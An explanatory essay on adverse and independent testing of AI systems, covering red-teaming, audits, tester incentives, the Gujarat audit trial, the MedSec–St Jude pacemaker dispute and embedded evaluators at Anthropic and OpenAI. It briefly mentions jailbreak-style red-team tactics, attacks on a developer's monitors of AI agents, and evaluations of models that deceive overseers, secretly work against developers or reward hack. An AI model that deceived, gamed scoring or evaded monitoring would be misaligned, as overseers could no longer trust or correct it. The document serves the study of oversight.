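# Adverse testing of AI systems: red teams and audits by people whose interests oppose the developer's

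## What adverse testing is and who carries it out

Adverse testing is the examination of an AI system by people who gain, or at least lose nothing, when the system fails. For example, a lawyer suing the developer (the company or body that built the system) of a hiring program is an adverse tester if she probes the program for bias to help win her case, but an engineer employed by the developer who looks for the same bias is not, however able or honest. The tester's interest is the defining difference, and it may affect how hard people look and what they do with what they find.

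Most outside testing of the leading AI models happens because a developer invites or hires the testers, so it is not adverse in this sense. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that independent evaluation still relies on the goodwill of a few companies. People in the field use several terms loosely, so defining a handful of them helps show where hostile testers fit in.

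### Red-teaming, audits and access

Red-teaming means searching for failures by acting as an attacker or hostile user would. A red-teamer might, for example, pose as a worried parent to coax a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison. The term comes from computer security, where red teams try to break into networks. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, note that its meaning widened in AI, where people who test text and image generators also try to provoke hateful, pornographic or plainly wrong output that an ordinary user might stumble on. The boundary between red-teaming and neighbouring practices, such as bug bounties (standing offers to pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report), is still unsettled. There is also disagreement about how adversarial red-teaming should be. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI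 Red Teaming*, object to treating it as a contest to break the system. In their view, a red team should work with the builders to find out which of the builders' actions or omissions could lead to failure in real use, and should start before building begins.

An audit checks a system or a company against a stated claim, standard or law. For example, Kalkar and colleagues report that SB 315, an Illinois statute of July 2026, will require large developers of the most advanced AI to undergo yearly independent audits on catastrophic risk from 2028. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) separates verification, which confirms a particular claim, such as how much computing power went into training a model, from evaluation, which measures or describes a system's properties more generally. An audit can involve both. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), by the US government's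 telecommunications agency, NTIA, lists whether a system performs as claimed among the first questions for an auditor. An audit can therefore end in a pass or a fail, whereas a red team that finds nothing has only a null result, and how informative that is depends on how well the team looked.

Testing is first-party when the developer does it, second-party when someone under contract to the developer does it, and third-party when the tester is independent of the developer. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) gives examples of all three. Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found discrimination against women. The consultancy ORCAA audited the hiring company HireVue under contract. The news organisation ProPublica, which had no contract with the vendor, examined a program that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending.

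People disagree about where second-party testing ends and third-party testing begins. Another hiring company, pymetrics, paid for an audit that several of its own employees co-wrote, then marketed it as a "third-party audit". Members of the research community that had published the study protested in an open letter. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, acknowledge that usage varies and that some people call any outside consultant a third party. They class an assessment of Facebook's entry into Myanmar as third-party, even though Facebook had engaged a nonprofit for it. It is safer to classify testers by whether they have a contract with the developer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) attributes much of the value of third-party work to its freedom from commercial and contractual ties to the developer. A tester hired by the developer lacks that freedom,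 even if the report is labeled third-party.

Testers also differ in how much of a system they can see. With black-box access, a tester sees only inputs and outputs. Someone who suspects a loan program of treating women and men differently, for example, can submit matched applications and compare the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities a language model assigns to each possible next word, which an attacker can use to judge whether a failed attempt came close. White-box access includes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its internal computations, so a tester can retrain the model slightly to find out whether it has a hidden dangerous ability. These categories follow *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which adds "outside-the-box" access to materials such as documentation,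 training data and the developer's own test results. A tester without an invitation usually has only black-box access. That is enough for some questions, including those about discrimination, according to NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), but not for others.

### Played and real opposition

*Farewell US Army's Red Team, Long Live Red Teaming*, an article in the Australian defence publication The Forge, quotes a definition from computer security in which a red team is a group "authorized and organized to emulate" an adversary's attack. An employee who attacks a system on a manager's instructions is playing that role, whereas a litigant who collects damages if the system fails is an actual adversary.

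The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a review by advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, describes red teams that an organisation sets up to challenge its own plans. The exchange "is not a win or lose game", because it should improve the skills or plans of the people being challenged. According to the board, such teams can fail because the bureaucracy captures them or because they start guessing at what the sponsor really wants. They can also ruin the process by leaking their findings to outsiders, because decision-makers then stop trusting them. This last restriction doesn't suit journalists or plaintiffs, who run tests in order to tell outsiders what they find.

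Psychologists have compared sincere opponents with appointed ones in decision-making groups, though not in AI laboratories. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared the number and quality of solutions people produced when they faced either a sincere dissenter or someone told to argue the other side. The sincere dissenter did better than all three versions of the role-player, which varied in whether the group knew the person's real opinion and what that opinion was. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, found in an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three that real disagreement within a group did more than the devil's-advocate technique to prevent one-sided searching for information.

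These results apply only partly to AI testing. The dissenters held a different opinion but did not stand to profit from anyone's failure, and no one in the experiments was looking for flaws in a machine. Still, the experiments give some reason to doubt that a company can get the full benefit of a real opponent by appointing someone to act as one.

### Origins

For centuries the Catholic Church appointed a devil's advocate, who had to write down every possible argument against a candidate for sainthood, even slight ones. Burtsell (1907), in *Advocatus Diaboli*, dates the office to 1587, under Pope Sixtus V, with a first formal mention some decades earlier. The devil's advocate was himself a Church official, and one of them, Prospero Lambertini, held the post for twenty years and later became Pope Benedict XIV. Military red teams are likewise insiders who take the opponent's side. Majumdar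 and colleagues trace the colour to a Prussian war game of 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy, and the RAND Corporation, a research body working for the US government, later used red for the Soviet Union in its Cold War simulations. The US military was formally using the term "red team" by the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). From the early 1970s a US Navy programme looked for weaknesses in American missile submarines that the Soviet Union might exploit. It was still running three decades later, which the Defense Science Board attributed partly to its freedom to criticise and its direct access to a senior official outside the submarine programme's management. In the 1980s the National Security Agency introduced red teams to computer security.

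The algorithm audits of the 2010s were carried out by outsiders whom the companies had not appointed and could not dismiss. ProPublica reported in 2016 that a risk-scoring program wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. In 2018 the Gender Shades study, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, exposed demographic disparities in commercial facial analysis. Raji and colleagues point out that the US standards institute had not been measuring such disparities in its own regular tests of face recognition. They credit third-party work of this kind with voluntary moratoriums, successful lawsuits and congressional hearings, but note that such work by journalists and academics is not always called an "audit".

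### What each tester gains and risks

Testers range from appointed opponents to uninvited ones. The table compares the main kinds of tester by what they gain when a flaw is disclosed and what an angry developer could take from them.

| Tester | Gain from a disclosed flaw | Risk in offending the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Staff red team | Credit inside the company and a better product | Jobs and promotion; legal trouble if members speak publicly |
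| Paid contractor | Proof of skill to show the next client | The contract and any repeat business |
| Nonprofit evaluator | Reputation, influence on policy, a case to put to donors | Early access to models and free use of them |
| Government institute | Evidence for policy and a justification for its budget | Access to unreleased models, where developers grant it voluntarily |
| Bounty hunter | A cash reward and standing among peers | The reward, the account, possibly a legal threat |
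| Rival company | Customers who leave the developer | Little, apart from a lawsuit or retaliation in kind |
| Rival government | Grounds for restricting or discrediting a foreign product | Little, apart from diplomatic friction |
| Critic or litigant | A story, a following, damages or a court order | The account, possibly a countersuit; no business to lose |

Rival companies, rival governments, critics and litigants are adverse testers under any definition. Bounty hunters are too, although the developer pays them, because they earn money only when they find a flaw. Staff and contractors are not, because disclosing a flaw embarrasses the organization that pays them.

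The evidence is best for staff and for outside researchers. Gillespie and colleagues note that employees who red-team have the security of a regular job but may be unable to refuse the work, and a confidentiality agreement may bar them from voicing concerns in public. Raji and colleagues recount how Google dismissed researchers from its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models. Contractors can lose control of their findings. HireVue, for example, put ORCAA's final report behind a confidentiality agreement, and critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) notes that outsiders who probe a model without a contract risk losing access to it or receiving legal threats. NTIA lists the likely grounds for such threats, including copyright, breach of contract and evasion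 of a service's terms of use.

What rivals gain and risk is largely inferred from their position, which can change with the system being tested. For example, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government institute, tests models before release in cooperation with their developers, so it has access to protect. It has also evaluated DeepSeek, a Chinese developer's model, which is one of the examples that Buck's *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* sorts by type. Because CAISI belongs to a rival government, a Chinese reader could fairly ask whether it wanted DeepSeek to do badly.

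### Independent evaluators who are not opponents

The best-known outside evaluators of AI are independent of developers but not opposed to them. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, accepts no payment for its evaluations and risk assessments, though it accepts access and free use of models from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. It lists fifteen model evaluations and marks twelve of them as partnerships with the developer. The other three, which had no company involvement, all concern Chinese models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also aims to find problems early enough for someone to fix them. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release tests by the institute and by CAISI found safety issues that the developers addressed before launch. Neither METR nor the institute gains if a developer fails, and both would have less to test if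 developers stopped cooperating.

Adan and colleagues define independence as the evaluator's ability to exercise its own judgement and communicate its findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and the access. They add two conditions: the evaluator must have the means to run and repeat tests, and the institutional stability to continue over time. An evaluator could meet all these conditions and still wish the developer well. Under the standard in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), even an embedded evaluator, an outside tester who works inside the developer's offices and systems for a period, can qualify as independent, provided it keeps full editorial control, manages its conflicts of interest and takes no payment that depends on the result.

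Independent evaluators differ in how much they depend on developers. Adan and colleagues cite research on the implicit pressure that dependent researchers feel to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access. Buck writes that Redwood, an AI safety research group, depends little on official relationships with developers, and that losing them would be a disappointment but "by no means an existential threat". That would put Redwood closer to the adverse end of the range than an evaluator whose main work requires unreleased models, though Redwood has no more wish to see a developer fail.

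The word "adversarial" can be confusing because it often describes the testers' method and not their interests. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, uses "adversarial testing" for structured attempts to get round a model's safeguards with techniques that malicious people might use. A developer's own staff can do this. *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (Bogen 2025) uses the same word for a degree of independence, on a scale from internal reviews to adversarial third-party audits, where auditors have less access but more credibility as their independence increases. A company that announces "adversarial testing" of a new model has told the public how the testers worked, but not who they were or what they stood to lose by reporting a failure.

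## Why a tester's incentives affect what is found

A tester's stake in the outcome can affect how hard she searches for flaws and how truthfully she reports what she finds. An arrangement that improves one can make the other worse. A bounty hunter who is paid only for finding flaws has a strong reason to keep looking, but also some reason to exaggerate minor ones. A consultant who hopes for repeat business has no reason to invent flaws, but little reason to look for them.

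### A simple search model

A little arithmetic shows the effect on effort. The model below is only an illustration, with made-up numbers.

Suppose an AI system has a serious flaw with probability q. If the flaw exists, a tester who searches for e days finds it with probability 1 − exp(−λe), where a larger λ means the flaw is easier to find. Each extra day adds less to her chances than the one before, and no number of days makes success certain. Each day of searching reduces her payoff by c. Her net reward for disclosing the flaw is b, which is what she gains (money, reputation, satisfaction) minus what she loses, such as a client.

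Her expected profit is qb(1 − exp(−λe)) − ce. It pays her to go on until the expected gain from a little more searching, λqb·exp(−λe) per day, has fallen to the daily cost, c. Her best effort is therefore

e* = (1/λ) ln(λqb/c),

or zero if the formula gives a negative number.

If q = 0.5, λ = 0.1, c = 1 and b = 100, the tester searches for 16 days and finds an existing flaw 80% of the time. If the developer is also her client and she expects a damaging report to cost her 70 in lost work, her net reward falls to 30. She then stops after 4 days, and her chance of finding an existing flaw falls to 33%. At b = 20 she doesn't search at all, because even the first day of searching would bring in, on average, no more than it costs.

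| Net reward b | Days of search | Chance of finding an existing flaw | Chance that a flaw exists if she reports none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 80% | 17% |
| 30 | 4 | 33% | 40% |
| 20 | 0 | 0% | 50% |

Nobody in this example lies. The tester who fears for her client reports everything she finds, but she finds less, so her null result is weaker evidence that there is no flaw. Even if the two testers' reports are worded identically, someone who put the chance of a flaw at 50% can lower that estimate to 17% after a null result from the tester with b = 100, but only to 40% after one from the tester with b = 30.

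The result depends on more than the reward. The chance of finding an existing flaw works out as 1 − c/(λqb), so a high b can make up for a low λ, and the other way round. An insider with b = 30 and λ = 0.1 does exactly as well as a hostile outsider with b = 100 whose poorer access cuts λ to 0.03, although the outsider needs about 14 days instead of 4. A system's good name matters as well. If testers think that a flaw has only a 10% chance of existing, even b = 100 won't get them to start. (A tester who can stop the moment she finds something would be willing to search for longer, up to 22 days at b = 100 and 7 at b = 30, but at b = 20 she still stays at home.)

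### Why two advocates may do better than one neutral investigator

The tester in this model looks only for faults, but a regulator or buyer usually also wants to know what is good about a system. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a reason why hiring one neutral person to investigate both may fail, and *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates and extends the argument.

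Imagine a city that uses an AI hiring program in one department. It should drop the program if there is evidence only of bias, extend it to every department if there is evidence only of benefits, and leave things as they are if there is evidence of both or neither. The city can't see how hard an investigator works, and decisions are easier to verify than evidence, so Dewatripont and Tirole assume that an investigator's pay can depend only on what the city decides.

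Suppose the city hires one neutral investigator and promises her a bonus if her work leads it to change course. She looks for evidence of bias and finds some. If she stops there, the city drops the program and she collects her bonus. If she goes on to look for benefits and finds those too, the findings cancel out, the city leaves things as they are, and she gets nothing, as if she had done no work. Paying her when the city leaves things as they are would be no better, because she could earn that money by doing nothing.

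Suppose each search costs 1 and has a 40% chance of producing evidence. An investigator who makes one search has a 40% chance of the bonus. If she makes both, she gets it only when exactly one succeeds, which has a probability of 2 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 48%. The second search therefore adds just 8 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least 12.5 to cover its cost of 1. With a bonus of 12.5, the city pays an average of 6 for work that costs 2. If each search had at least a 50% chance of success, the second would not raise her chance of the bonus, and no bonus would induce her to make it.

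Now suppose the city hires two people, one who earns a bonus only if it drops the program and one who earns a bonus only if it extends it. The critic earns her bonus when she finds evidence and her opponent doesn't, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%. A bonus of about 4.2 therefore covers her costs on average, and the same is true for her opponent. The city expects to pay 2 in total, which is just the cost of the work, and someone has looked for evidence on each side. A developer already has plenty of staff looking for evidence in its product's favour, so on this argument an adverse tester is useful because they look for evidence against it.

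Beniers and colleagues assume that agents can neither forge nor conceal evidence, which is a strong assumption about a hostile tester. They also show that the scheme becomes more expensive when evidence arrives over time. Once the critic has produced evidence of bias, her opponent can at best tie. A tie pays nothing, so he gives up unless the city pays for ties as well. Having the advocates work in turn is cheaper, but the decision takes longer. According to *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, adding experts with a stake in the decision, even opposed ones, can leave a decision-maker worse off because each expert then searches less.

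*Partisan Advocates* extends the theory to contracts in which a client can pay for the evidence itself, as in a bug bounty, and still finds partisans cheaper to hire than impartial agents.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best experimental evidence on auditors' incentives comes from industrial pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for 233 randomly chosen plants, which they compared over 2009 and 2010 with 240 plants that stayed in the old system (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

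The old system produced very unreliable audit reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so auditors were presumably skipping measurements. Duflo and colleagues checked the reports by sending engineers to take the same readings at the same places. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 93% of plants within the legal limit, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found 59% over the limit and only 19% in that band. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

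Under the reform, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so plants could not choose lenient auditors or dismiss strict ones. A central fund, rather than the plant, paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced back-checks, repeating a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

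False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, or 23 percentage points, under the reform. Several audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported fewer plants as compliant in the reformed one, so the improvement didn't come simply from better firms signing up. Cheating continued on a smaller scale. In the reformed system, 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

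Plants in the reformed system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the most extreme readings are capped. The dirtiest plants, for which the regulator saves its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, made nearly all the cuts. As a result, the share of readings within the legal limit rose by a statistically insignificant 2.7 percentage points.

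The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so it can't show how much each contributed or whether any of them would work alone. The accuracy bonus started a year later, but for every auditor in the reformed system at once, so the experiment can't isolate its effect either. But reported pollution at these plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus began. Duflo and colleagues take this as evidence that the bonus had a separate effect, provided nothing else changed at the same time.

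*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a companion report by the same team, describes a separate arm of the trial in which extra staff doubled government inspections from about two to four a year. Plants received more citations, but in a preliminary analysis their pollution didn't fall significantly. The team suggests this is because an inspection is still several steps away from a penalty.

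Gujarat's auditors earned a bonus for accuracy and gained nothing extra by catching a polluter, so they were not adverse testers. The trial is therefore good evidence for making testers independent of the people they test and for checking their work, but it is no evidence that hostility helps. The auditors' search was also fairly easy because they knew which chemicals to measure and where, whereas people who test AI systems often don't know in advance what kind of failure to look for. An AI evaluator also can't adopt all of the trial's reforms on its own. METR, for example, takes no payment for its evaluations, but a developer can still decide whether to give it access.

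### How hostile testers can mislead

Gujarat's reformers had to deal with auditors who were too lenient, but hostile testers may be too harsh. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) explain why this fault tends to accompany hard work. In their model, a decision-maker consults an adviser who can put effort into learning something and can withhold what he learns but not falsify it. An adviser who disagrees with the decision-maker works harder, partly because he wants to change her mind and partly because she will suspect him of hiding something if he reports nothing. He also withholds more, because some of what he learns would push her further towards a decision he thinks is wrong.

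Che and Kartik conclude that a decision-maker should pick an adviser who disagrees with her at least a little, because a slight disagreement makes him work noticeably harder, with almost no loss from withheld evidence. If his effort were fixed, she would do better with someone who agreed with her. They also advise her not to delegate the decision, because an adviser who can decide for himself has nobody to persuade. For AI testing, this would favour sceptical testers over hostile ones, although the model is mainly about differences of opinion, not financial stakes in the result.

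MedSec, a cybersecurity firm, had a financial stake in its findings about St Jude Medical, an American maker of pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. It examined devices from several manufacturers and found St Jude's the worst. According to a Reuters report in the Lincoln Daily News, MedSec had gone 18 months without revenue when it offered its findings to Muddy Waters, an investment firm known for short selling, or betting that a company's share price will fall. On 25 August 2016 Muddy Waters announced its bet against St Jude and published the findings, in a report that Hedge Fund Alpha's *Muddy Waters Is Short St. Jude Medical, Inc. (STJ)* reproduces. MedSec's pay depended partly on Muddy Waters' profits from the bet. St Jude's shares fell by as much as 10% that day.

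MedSec had largely finished its search when the two firms met, so the bet can't have motivated all of it unless MedSec had some such deal in mind from the start. But the bet did pay for the work, and MedSec expected the proceeds to help it develop technology for securing medical devices.

Critics attacked the report within days. *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say* (Pressman, 2016) describes a review in which University of Michigan researchers produced the same error messages that MedSec had offered as proof of an attack, with no security flaw involved. They called the evidence inconclusive but were careful not to call the report false. The security expert Robert Graham went further and accused Muddy Waters of spin and "outright lies".

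St Jude said that MedSec had examined outdated software. According to the trade magazine MPO, it also said that the device seemed to have been tested outside a human body. Healthcare Dive quoted the company's chief technology officer as saying that a video of a supposedly crashed pacemaker in fact showed a security feature at work. In September St Jude sued both firms. Fortune's *Medical Supplier St. Jude Is Suing Short Seller Muddy Waters* (2016) reported that the suit accused them of knowingly spreading false information to profit from a lower share price. Muddy Waters had also called for a recall of one type of device that MedSec never tested, because it assumed that the device shared the others' flaws.

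NetSec.news' *St. Jude Medical Faces New Allegations of Medical Device Vulnerabilities* reported that Muddy Waters' lawyers then brought in outside experts through the security company Bishop Fox, which found the claims "by and large, accurate". One of the experts describes the work in *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical*. The team used cheap tools, a laptop and MedSec's software to modify one of St Jude's home monitors and make it send commands to a defibrillator from several feet away, all in under three hours.

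Readers could reasonably discount experts paid by one side, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and ICS-CERT, a cybersecurity unit of the Department of Homeland Security, also investigated the claims. Mezher's *FDA, DHS Find Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities in St. Jude Heart Devices* (January 2017) reported that both had confirmed flaws in the home monitor. In August, ICS-CERT's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) credited MedSec with finding flaws in the pacemakers themselves. Morris (2017) covered the accompanying recall. The table compares the main claims of 2016 with what came out later.

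| Claim in August 2016 | What came out later |
|---|---|
| Attackers can interfere with the devices by radio | Confirmed. ICS-CERT found that someone nearby could send a pacemaker unauthorised commands |
| Attackers can drain the battery | Confirmed for pacemakers by ICS-CERT |
| Error messages prove that an attack crashed a pacemaker | Not shown. The Michigan researchers got the same messages without a security flaw |
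| Hackers with little skill could exploit key flaws | Doubtful. ICS-CERT judged that an attack would take high skill |
| A recall would probably stop sales for about two years and remove nearly half of St Jude's revenue | Largely wrong. Mezher found no recall or halt in sales by January 2017, and the recall that Morris covered required only a software update |

The update took about three minutes in a clinic, and the American Hospital Association (2017) noted that there were no known cases of the flaws harming patients. The parties quietly settled the lawsuit in February 2018, according to Medtech Insight's *Abbott Issues New Cybersecurity Patch For Cardiac Devices*, so the court never ruled on whether Muddy Waters had misled investors.

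A tester hired by St Jude had found serious problems more than two years before MedSec's findings came out. The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2017) to Abbott, which had bought St Jude, describes a security assessment that St Jude commissioned, dated April 2014. The assessors warned that an attacker could exploit a universal unlock code built into the company's defibrillators. MedSec later found a universal key that made a defibrillator accept shock commands, which Bishop Fox's team confirmed. This is very probably the same weakness. According to the FDA, St Jude failed to carry the assessors' findings accurately into its own risk ratings, and so rated as acceptable several risks that the assessors considered poorly controlled. In this case the hired tester's search had worked well enough, and the hostile testers added publicity that the company couldn't ignore.

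### Whether checks can limit the bias

One reply to the case against hostile testers is that their motives hardly matter if other people can reproduce their evidence and the developer has a right to answer it. The tester would still have a reason to search hard but would gain much less by exaggerating.

The search model gives this some support. Suppose a tester has searched and found nothing, and will earn nothing if she stays silent. If she invents a flaw, she has a probability p of being exposed and losing d in reputation or damages; otherwise she earns b. She does better by staying honest only if pd is greater than (1 − p)b. With b = 100 and a one-in-five chance of exposure, similar to the rate of back-checks in Gujarat, d has to exceed 400. If almost anyone can rerun the test, so that p = 0.9, a d of about 11 is enough. The same large reward that motivates a tester to search for 16 days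 also makes fraud more tempting, so larger rewards need stronger checks.

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, reach a compatible result for rival sources of information. Under some conditions, when hiding or falsifying evidence is burdensome, greater openness by one source encourages openness in the other. When disclosing evidence is burdensome instead, the effect reverses, and an audience can end up worse off for having an extra source. This is an argument for making it easy to submit a genuine flaw and burdensome to submit a false one.

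In the St Jude case the checks worked, but slowly. Muddy Waters sensibly withheld technical details that could help attackers, but this made its claims hard for outsiders to test. The press reported the Michigan researchers' doubts within a week, while official confirmation took more than four months. A short seller can profit long before then, whether or not its claims are true. A bug bounty is better in this respect because it pays only if the flaw is valid.

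Reproducing a result also can't reveal what a tester left out. Someone who repeats a published attack on a chatbot learns that it can work, but not how many other attacks failed or how often an ordinary user would run into the problem. Frequency matters because the same prompt may get ninety-nine harmless answers and one dangerous one. A log of every attempt would settle this, but a hostile tester has little reason to volunteer one. Reproduction can't test forecasts either. The St Jude claims that others could check by experiment held up much better than the predictions about recalls and revenue, which mattered most to investors.

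A right of answer helps with omissions, because the developer knows what is missing and wants people to hear it. During the lawsuit, Muddy Waters published an excerpt from a settlement proposal by Abbott, apparently to suggest that the company wanted to impede government inquiries. Abbott told the Star Tribune that the excerpt was genuine but stopped just before a sentence saying the company did not wish to interfere with the inquiries (*Muddy Waters takes to Twitter in latest dispute with Abbott Labs*).

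But developers have their own reasons to mislead. In 2016 St Jude assured patients that independent third parties had confirmed the security of its devices, while it also held the 2014 assessment. A right of answer may therefore give the public two slanted accounts instead of one. That can still be an improvement. Beniers and colleagues cite earlier work by Milgrom and Roberts, which found that even a naive decision-maker is more likely to receive information when the interested parties want different things. A referee helps a great deal, though. The FDA could inspect St Jude's factory and read its internal files, and a dispute about an AI model would need a referee with comparable access.

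The timing of the answer matters too. A developer that hears about a flaw before publication can correct a tester's mistakes and prepare a fix, but it can also use the time to suppress the finding. People disagree about how much notice an uninvited tester owes a company. MedSec and Muddy Waters gave St Jude none, saying they didn't trust it to put patients before profits. They stood to gain from the surprise, which is a good reason to doubt their explanation, but the company's handling of the 2014 assessment makes it more believable.

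## How outside testers are chosen, paid and placed inside companies

Assessors hired by St Jude reported serious flaws in 2014, but the company controlled their report, and the public learned of it from a regulator three years later. AI developers have similar control over most of the outsiders who test their unreleased models. A developer usually chooses the testers, decides whether to pay them and how long they keep access, and has some say over what they publish. These testers are independent evaluators or contractors, not adverse testers, and how independent they are in practice depends a good deal on the terms they accept.

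### Two programmes for embedded evaluators

For several years, companies usually lent their models to outside testers. OpenAI, for example, has given outside groups early versions of its models since GPT-4, and lets them apply their own methods to questions such as whether a model can deceive its overseers. Evaluators then began working inside the companies for short periods. In work METR published in March 2026, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. One employee each from METR and Redwood later did much the same at OpenAI, with a similar result.

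In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a much larger arrangement, in which every leading developer would give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators could check the developer's safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to going first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz 2026).

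Anthropic began hosting outside evaluators in October. It says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. It would rather show the material to evaluators and have them publish reasoned conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR evaluators moved into Anthropic's offices and that the company can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can still remove material from their reports before publication, a right it describes as narrow.

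OpenAI followed on 16 November with four agreements, each covering a separate question. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. Goodfire, a company that analyses models' internal workings, will monitor and debug training. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour.

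| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Announcement | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Access | Like an employee's | Negotiated separately for each assessor |
| Subject | Risk assessment of the company's models and practices | A particular question for each assessor |
| Publication | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | Terms vary; OpenAI can seek redactions from Apollo and Transluce |

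Several researchers complained that OpenAI's terms fell well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Von Arx argues that employees are valuable because they point out what outsiders have overlooked.

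OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said they were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That may well be true, but Altman promised something different. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and approves of all four assessors, but points out that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and didn't mention Altman's pledge. Under the Accord, companies agreed to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, which OpenAI is plausibly doing.

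Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing what an employee told it unless OpenAI formally attests to the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This kind of rule protects readers from rumors, but an employee's warning about something Apollo can't check may reach the public only as a note that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement.

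### One pilot in detail

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out Transluce's conditions in unusual detail. Transluce staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December 2026 to find out how well the company's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task properly.

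For this, the testers get access to a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). OpenAI will also show them a selection of its tests, a large number of transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and documents in which it argues that its models are safe. The testers can run some of their own tests and ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says this is not employee-like access.

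Each member of the team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is unavoidable because members will see trade secrets. But a developer could in principle use the same power to keep out a known critic, and the public would probably never hear about it.

Neither Transluce nor its staff will take payment for the pilot, but OpenAI supplies computing power, devices and desks. The two organisations also plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but haven't settled the details. Like a consultant hoping for repeat business, Transluce could therefore lose the later assessment if the first visit goes badly, although that work brings in no fee.

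Disputes over access or redactions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that doesn't resolve them, Transluce can raise its concerns with the committee directly. The committee is independent of the company's management but is still part of the organisation being tested, and under these terms an assessor has no further appeal if the committee rejects its concerns.

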